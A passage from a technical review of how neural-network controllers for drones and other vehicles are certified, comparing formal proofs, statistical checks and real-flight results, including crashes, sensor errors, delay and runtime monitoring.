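Of these problems, path tracking comes closest to controlling a small ground vehicle. α,β-CROWN took under 4 seconds on both versions, while dReal took about two minutes. The regions were about five times larger than those of the best earlier method. This kind of proof is therefore already routine for a two-state model of a ground vehicle, but the cart-pole, which has two more states, took 21 hours.

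For the planar quadrotor, the two-stage method's estimated region is about 150,000 times larger in volume than the one from Shi and colleagues' method, or roughly seven times wider in each direction. However, only a search for violations supports that figure. The formal proof shows only that V falls in a thin band at V = 0.2, so flights can't leave the set inside the band. This makes V a barrier function, but the proof doesn't rule out the drone moving around inside the set forever.

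Li and colleagues simulated more than a million flights of the 12-state quadrotor, and all converged. Yet longer searches often still found states that violated the condition. The controller may be excellent, since a flight can converge even if V rises briefly, but the certificate is false at those states. The evidence for this drone is therefore statistical.

#### A ten-state quadrotor

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, proved a different property, contraction, for a more complete drone model. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate. The drone therefore converges to any feasible path the designer chooses, because that path is itself a trajectory of the system. A second network learns the measure of distance in which the trajectories converge.

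The contraction condition requires that a certain 10 × 10 matrix never stretch this distance. The tool bounds each entry of the matrix over a whole box of states. Checking every combination of extreme entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, but a known theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The paper also rearranges the condition to reduce the dependency problem described earlier. In its one-dimensional example, the standard form gives a computed upper limit of 1.5, which is inconclusive, while the rearranged form gives exactly zero, which is enough for the proof.

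Training and certification took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The region covers ±10 m in each position coordinate, ±5 m/s in each velocity and ±22.5 degrees in roll and pitch. It is much larger than the starting set in the competition's quadrotor problem.

But a flight can leave this region, and the proof then no longer applies. To rule that out, the designer has to show that a tube around the path stays inside the region. With the paper's simple bounds, a drone hovering at the centre can start with a combined error of at most about 0.056, in mixed units of metres, metres per second and radians. That allows a position error of 5.6 cm or a tilt of 3 degrees if everything else is exact. A more precise calculation of the tube might allow larger errors. The guaranteed convergence is also slow, taking about seven seconds to halve the distance to the path. In simulation, some flights left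 the region and still came back to their paths.

The network commands how fast thrust and the three attitude angles change, so a real drone would need an inner layer to carry out these commands. In the model, the commands take effect instantly and have no size limit. Harapanahalli and colleagues defer to future work both input limits and a region that flights can't leave.

#### Evidence that stops short of a proof

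*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) trains barrier functions for a planar aircraft and a quadrotor, but checks the quadrotor's barrier condition only at individual states. None of the 48 fast quadrotor starts that the barrier accepted ended in a collision. If those starts were independent, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the collision probability is below about 6%.

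A planar-quadrotor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them without trigonometric functions. A proof on this benchmark covers only the approximation. To extend it to the original equations, a designer would need a bound on the approximation error.

### A quadratic certificate for the inner layer

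For comparison, consider the velocity loop with a gain of 5 per second and a tilt lag of 0.2 seconds. With v for the speed error and a for the acceleration, and with a constant command, the loop is

v′ = a,  a′ = −25v − 5a

A suitable Lyapunov function is

V = 24v² + (v + a)²

Differentiating gives V′ = −(50v² + 10va + 8a²), which is negative unless v and a are both zero. This completes the proof for the linear model, and it covers every state, including those arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. For a linear loop with twelve states, a computer can find such a function in a fraction of a second by solving 78 linear equations.

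The tilt limit makes the quadratic certificate much less useful. The loop is linear only while the speed error is below 0.72 m/s, so from level flight the certificate covers errors of up to about 0.7 m/s. A designer can do better by hand here. Let φ(v) be the braking demand 5v, clipped at 3.6 m/s². The function

5∫φ(v)dv + a²/2

changes at the rate −5a², so it never rises. The drone can stay at zero acceleration only if v is also zero, so the loop converges from any speed. This argument relies on the loop having just two states and a known formula. Nobody can write a comparable function by inspection for a network with thousands of weights.

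### What the learned controller gains and what the proof costs

A learned controller and certificate can, in principle, cover large tilts and saturated motors, where a quadratic certificate proves little. The published results do not show how large this advantage is. Li and colleagues, in their two-stage work, and Shi and colleagues compare neural methods with one another rather than with a well-tuned linear law, and they measure region size and verification time instead of tracking accuracy.

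The proof can take hours to compute, and it relies on a model that omits wind. A discrete-time certificate covers the vehicle only at the controller's updates, while a continuous-time one assumes that the network updates continuously. Neither covers a command held between samples unless the designer also bounds the vehicle's motion during that interval. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) identifies high-dimensional systems and incomplete state information as the main obstacles to wider use, and a camera-guided drone faces both.

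The designer also has to repeat the check whenever the network's weights change. The inner layer's certificate doesn't need to be rechecked when they change, but it covers only how well the drone follows commands. The learned certificate covers the whole task, including where the drone ends up.

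## Whether the guarantee survives on the real vehicle

A proof about a model applies to a real vehicle only if the model's assumptions hold in flight. Engineers can check that only by measuring the vehicle and flying it. In a direct test by Cao and colleagues, a design that had passed every check in simulation crashed in flight.

### Training and checking tiny networks

Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons per layer. The quadrotor versions had between 44 and 1,604 weights and biases. They took all twelve state variables as input and set the thrust of each rotor 50 or 100 times a second.

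Cao and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which improves the weights by trial and error without computing gradients:

1. Take a set of starting states and random disturbances, and pick out the simulated flights on which the current network does worst.
2. Draw a random change ζ for the weights θ. Add it to make one altered network and subtract it to make another. Repeat for many random changes.
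3. Simulate the altered networks on the chosen flights. Score each by its average reward minus a penalty for breaking the safety limits.
4. Move the weights towards the changes that helped:

θ ← θ + (α/t) Σ (h₊ − h₋) ζ

Here α sets the size of the step, t is the number of altered networks, and h₊ and h₋ are the scores of the two networks in a pair.

Once a network meets the limits on every training flight, the software tests it on new random flights. If any fail, the software adds them to the training set and resumes training. If none fail, it enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process until no larger region passes. The first region is an ellipsoid calculated from a linear model of the vehicle. Each check was meant to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure was at most 1%.

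| Design | Passed at 50 Hz | Passed at 100 Hz | On the real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, evolution strategy | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Completed the course |
| Network plus linear controller, evolution strategy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Crashed at both rates |
| Network alone, reinforcement learning | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Not flown |
| Network plus linear controller, reinforcement learning | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Not flown |

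The network alone failed only at the smallest sizes, which were 2 and 4 neurons per layer at 50 Hz and 2 at 100 Hz. Among the networks that passed, larger ones tended to have smaller verified regions, because an evolution strategy estimates the best update direction less accurately when there are more weights. All the networks trained by reinforcement learning failed an easier check that covered only the first region and ignored performance.

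The safety limits were loose, allowing a simulated drone to stray up to 4 m from the origin along each horizontal axis and tilt by up to 86 degrees. The real flight cage was only 4 m wide, so a policy could pass the check and still fly the drone into the cage.

### Two crashes in still air

For the flights, Cao and colleagues chose the best policy of each type, giving equal weight to its worst simulated performance and the size of its verified region. The networks with a linear controller had done better on average by both measures, but in flight they crashed on the waypoint course at both update rates.

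Bad luck is unlikely to explain the crashes. If the 1% bound had held on the real vehicle, the chance of both policies crashing would have been at most 1 in 10,000. Counting each course as ten separate flights raises that only to about 1 in 100. The success of the network alone is much weaker evidence, since two clean runs of one policy would show with 95% confidence only that its failure probability is below 78%. Tests on a single platform can therefore refute a claimed 1% bound, but supporting one would take hundreds of flights.

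Cao and colleagues think the linear controller's approximate model was at fault. To support this, they ran the policies in a second simulator, Gazebo, using the manufacturer's model of the drone. The combined policy outperformed the network alone there, and they take this as a sign that the combined policy works well when the model is nearly right. The results on the real cart-pole also fit this explanation. The combined policy oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and continuously at 100 Hz, while the network alone balanced the pole at both rates.

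These results don't isolate the cause. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, flew a linear controller of the same kind without a network. The controller was slow but completed a waypoint course in still air, and it failed only when they added a high-power fan. If the two linear controllers had similar gains, the learned correction probably contributed to the crashes, perhaps because it had adapted to errors that existed only in the simulator. One could test this by varying the simulated mass, thrust and delay until the combined policy fails.

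The noise added in training represented model error poorly. At each update, the simulator changed every sensor reading by a random percentage with a standard deviation of 5%, and every motor command by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1% of its range. Independent errors like these mostly cancel, so over one second at 50 Hz their sum is typically about 7 times the size of a single error. A weak battery or a misplaced centre of mass produces a constant error, which sums to 50 times its size over the same period.

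### Does a larger verified region help?

Curcio and colleagues enlarged the verified region to 224 times the volume of the initial ellipsoid for the quadrotor and 6.14 times for the cart-pole. Both increases are equivalent to widening the region by about 57% in every direction, because the quadrotor has twelve states and the cart-pole has four. The initial ellipsoid has a mathematical certificate for a linear model, with no time limit, while the larger region has a statistical guarantee for flights of fixed length in a nonlinear simulator.

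They argue that a policy needs a large region to work on real hardware. Their evidence comes from policies saved after the first stage of training, which had passed the same 1% check, but only on the initial region. One of these failed to balance the real cart-pole. Neither of the two first-stage quadrotor policies completed the course in Gazebo, but the final policies did.

The final policies had also trained for longer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the region from the effect of training. A large region is not enough to prevent a crash. At 50 Hz, the regions of the combined policies in the micro-network study had expanded on average 94% of the way to the largest region the limits allowed, and the policy selected for flight still crashed.

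### What a clean sample supports

The earlier argument for 459 clean runs works for any bound. To support a bound of ε on the failure probability with confidence 1 − δ, a designer needs N clean runs such that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ,  or roughly N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

| Bound on failure probability | Clean runs needed for 99% confidence | Chance of at least one failure in 100 flights at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 63% |
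| 0.1% | 4,603 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 0.01% |

The length of each simulated flight also matters. If each simulation lasts five seconds, a ten-minute flight contains 120 such periods. With an independent 1% chance of failure in each period, the flight would fail 70% of the time.

A simulator can produce 4.6 million runs, but a drone would need almost nine months of continuous flying to make that many five-second flights. Extra simulated runs reduce only the sampling uncertainty. They would not have prevented the two crashes, because running an inaccurate simulator more times does not show how the real vehicle differs from it.

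The stated confidence also has to be justified. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) calls a sampling procedure sound if, over many repetitions, its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence. A common textbook formula is unsound when no run fails, because it then gives a failure probability of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Curcio and colleagues report 0% violation rates for their own policies, meaning that the sample contained no failures, and correctly interpret these rates as a bound of 1%.

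Repeated checks weaken the guarantee. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) gives the theorem behind these checks, which limits the chance that a single check passes a policy whose failure probability exceeds ε to at most δ. But the training loop may check many policies before it accepts one. If δ is 1% and fifty policies that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time are checked, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Using new samples for each check doesn't prevent this. Dividing δ by fifty does correct for it, and raises the requirement only from 459 runs per check to 848, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

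Designers also shouldn't tune a policy and verify it on the same flights. Smith and colleagues use a standard formula for problems in which the sample itself determines d adjustable numbers:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

Tuning one number takes 1,121 runs for a 1% bound at 99% confidence. The formula requires a convex optimisation problem, and neural network training is not convex, so the sensible choice is to test the finished network on new samples.

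Finally, the guarantee depends on how the designer samples the starting states. In twelve dimensions, almost all of an ellipsoid's volume lies near its surface. A half-width copy of the region contains only 1/4,096 of its volume, so 459 uniform samples would usually include no start from that inner part, where a hovering drone spends most of its time. Simulated flights pass through it as they settle, but only on paths that start farther out. On a waypoint course, each new target also gives the drone a new starting state, which depends on the previous leg and may not follow the sampled distribution.

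### When the estimated state is wrong

Curcio and colleagues flew their drone in an indoor arena, where a motion-capture system measured its state. A drone outdoors has to estimate its state from satellite positioning, inertial sensors and cameras, with larger errors. A safety filter can allow for these errors if a bound on them is known. With 3.6 m/s² of braking available, the braking barrier allows a measured speed of up to 3.8 m/s at a measured distance of 2 m. If the distance may be wrong by 10 cm and the speed by 0.3 m/s, that limit falls to 3.4 m/s.

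With a learned policy, estimation error also changes the command. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat the sensor, estimator, controller and vehicle as one system. Because the controller is fixed, the only remaining inputs are disturbances and estimation errors, which an adversary is assumed to control. The analysis computes the smallest safety margin that the adversary can force from each state. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands the network could give for any estimate within the error bound. The adversary may then choose any command between those bounds, which keeps the result sound but makes it conservative.

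Lin and colleagues' first case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on simulated test images and proved safety for error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of them. When the bounds covered 99.7%, the original steering gains were unsafe under the worst errors, but other gains remained safe.

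A coverage of 99.68% per image can mean much lower coverage over a whole run. At 20 images per second, a 20-second run would include 400 images. If the errors were independent, at least one would exceed the bound in 72% of runs. One such error may do no harm, because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every instant, but the proof no longer covers that run.

In the second case, a rover drives at 1 m/s around obstacles in the dark. The bound on its position error grows by 10 cm per second on each axis until the rover switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. Lin and colleagues tested random sampling by simulating 10,000 runs from each state on their grid, with random errors and a conventional controller whose commands they could enumerate. The sampling missed many unsafe states that the exact analysis found, because random errors tend to cancel out, while the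 most dangerous error can push steadily in one direction. Noise added during statistical verification has the same weakness.

For a network-controlled rover, Lin and colleagues' method produced unsafe sets a third to a half the volume of those from an established set-based tool. But the method needs a grid, so it can't be used on a twelve-state quadrotor.

### Replacing the camera with a model

A camera makes the problem harder because no simple equation gives the image at each vehicle state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a small network to generate the images from the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting. A verifier can then bound all the images the network produces over a range of lighting, the commands that follow from them, and the vehicle's resulting motion.

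Their test vehicle is a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. It has two state variables, distance and speed, and a 32 × 32 pixel camera. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and marked a cell unsafe if they found any collision that started from it.

| Images | Camera model | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier generative network | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
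| Colour | New world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

An earlier method had left 38% of the greyscale cells unresolved. Nearly all the unresolved colour cells were still waiting for analysis. The unsafe cells are weak evidence about the network, because given the model's braking limit, no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting region.

These are strong results for image-based control, but they depend on the camera model, which Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested on simulated images. On held-out colour images, the model scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.49 for the earlier generative network. They state that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces. The proof doesn't cover a reflection or a dirty lens that the model can't produce.

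Accuracy and ease of verification also conflicted. With the same computing budget, the tool verified 120 cells for a simple network that estimated distance from the image, but only 10 for a larger network whose errors were less than half as big.

### A racing car among shiny walls

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of verification on real hardware. A network used distances from a laser scanner to steer a car, about a tenth the size of a racing car, through hallways at up to 2.4 m/s. The tool Verisig checked that the car stayed at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds.

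The scanner produced 1,081 distances per scan, but Verisig could handle only about 40. The steering network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time. Most of the time went to the vehicle and sensor models, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately.

When the team covered the reflective surfaces, the verified networks drove safely about 90% of the time, though the remaining faulty laser readings still caused crashes. With the surfaces uncovered, the car crashed more often. Each proof was correct for its sensor model, in which every ray returned the true distance to a wall. Adding the observed faults to the simulation reproduced the unsafe behaviour, but Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that drove safely despite them.

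Later work changed the sensor model. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds random noise to each of 21 rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats reflected rays as adversarial errors, because they appear in the scan as gaps in the wall. The adversarial model fits the crashes better, since small noise around the true distance never makes a wall disappear. But an error bound large enough to hide a wall on every ray would make a safety proof impossible. A designer could instead assume that at most three of the 21 rays are faulty at once. That would leave 1,330 combinations of rays to check per scan, and the assumption would need testing in the building where the car will drive.

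### Delay

A simple loop shows how much delay matters. Suppose a controller corrects a speed error v using a measurement that is τ seconds old:

v′(t) = −k v(t − τ)

The loop becomes unstable once kτ exceeds π/2. A velocity loop with k = 5 per second therefore tolerates delays of up to 310 ms, but a body-rate loop with k = 40 per second tolerates only 39 ms, so a 60 ms delay would destabilise it. An inner loop that runs on the drone avoids the radio link's delay. This may help explain why, in Kaufmann and colleagues' flights, policies that commanded body rates tolerated a 60 ms communication delay and those that set rotor thrusts did not.

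Computing the network's output adds little delay. On the microcontroller that Cao and colleagues used for their timing tests, the slowest network took 2.6% of a 10 ms control period, and its run time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds. Sensors, radio links and motors are more likely to cause timing problems.

A designer can include a fixed delay in a proof by treating the commands that have not yet taken effect as extra states. At 50 Hz, a 60 ms delay covers three updates. With four motor commands per update, the delay adds twelve states to the quadrotor's twelve, which makes an already difficult calculation much harder.

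### Number precision

Engineers often shrink a network to fit a small chip by rounding its weights or removing some of them. Cao and colleagues warn that shrinking a network after verification invalidates the statistical guarantee, because the compressed network is a different policy. They avoid the problem by training small networks from the start. The quadrotor network has 1,604 weights and biases and takes up 7.1 kB, which is consistent with storing them as ordinary 32-bit numbers.

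Using lower-precision numbers in the network can visibly change a drone's behaviour. If an 8-bit number represents positions from −4 to 4 m, its values are about 3 cm apart, and the network can't respond to smaller movements. The designer has to verify the rounded network, or bound how far its output can differ from the original's and treat the difference as a disturbance.

Compressing the network doesn't affect the inner layer's own guarantees, but that layer's arithmetic still needs checking. Rounding can also affect verification tools, so Akinwande and colleagues repeat any simulated collision in higher precision before accepting it as real.

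### Wind beyond the assumed limit

The fan test shows that a mathematical certificate does not protect against conditions it leaves out. The linear controller was certified for its nominal model but failed in the fan's airflow. A network trained with sensor and motor noise completed the course with the lowest average tracking error, both with and without the fan. A network trained without noise was faster but less steady.

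Some guarantees weaken gradually when the wind exceeds its assumed limit. In the simple velocity loop, doubling the acceleration caused by the wind from 1 to 2 m/s² raises the guaranteed speed limit only from 2.2 to 2.4 m/s, as long as the motors don't saturate.

A barrier with a fixed braking limit can fail abruptly. In the wall example, the barrier ignored a wind acceleration of 1 m/s², which carried the drone across the line at 2 m/s. Before relying on a proof, a designer should therefore calculate what happens when each assumption is wrong by a plausible amount.

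### Bounds from measured errors

Instead of guessing an error bound, a designer can measure errors on the real vehicle. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a bound with a stated probability, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. The steps are:

1. Fly n test flights and record the largest error in each.
2. Sort these n values from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted failure rate α, use the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound.

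With 99 flights and α = 1%, the bound is the largest error recorded, and the largest error in the next flight has at least a 99% probability of staying within it. Using one value per flight avoids the problem with the taxiing aircraft, where the bound held for a high proportion of images but most runs still had an error outside it.

This 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 test flights that the designer might have recorded. Up to 37% of the time, the recorded set gives a bound that has more than a 1% chance of being exceeded. To be 99% confident that this chance is at most 1%, the designer needs 459 flights, the same number as for a clean statistical check.

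Conformal prediction also requires the new flight to be exchangeable with the test flights, meaning that their order carries no information about their errors. A windier day or an ageing battery breaks this condition. A change to the controller can also break it, because it leads the vehicle into different states. Adjusting the safety filter to use the measured bound changes the flights too, so the designer should then collect new data with the adjusted filter switched on.

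### Detecting a broken assumption

A monitor can check an assumption during flight, like Fisac and colleagues' monitor, which compared measured accelerations with the model's limit. The check takes time because sensors are noisy. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the measured speed differs by 0.2 m/s from the closest value the model allows. If the wind's acceleration exceeds its limit by 1 m/s², the alarm comes after 0.2 seconds, when the excess has moved an uncorrected drone 2 cm. If the excess is only 0.1 m/s², the alarm comes after 2 seconds, when it has moved the drone 20 cm. The safety margin has to cover this movement as well as the distance the drone needs to respond.

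The backup controller that takes over after an alarm must rely on assumptions that still hold. Full braking may not save a drone if the monitor has just detected wind too strong for the drone to brake against. A monitor is more useful when it triggers early enough for the vehicle to slow down, land or move to a sheltered area. The monitor may also miss some faults. A laser reading that shows a gap where there is a wall can look normal, so detecting the error may require a second sensor or a map.

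Lin and colleagues show how a vehicle can act before its assumption fails. For each state, they calculate how long a rover can drive in the dark before its growing position error could make a collision unavoidable. The rover turns on its headlights before that time runs out, which resets the error and uses less energy than leaving them on. In simulation, the rover stayed safe when it started from points that had led to collisions without lights. It doesn't have to detect a large position error because the method relies on a known limit on how fast the error grows, but that limit must be measured on the real rover.
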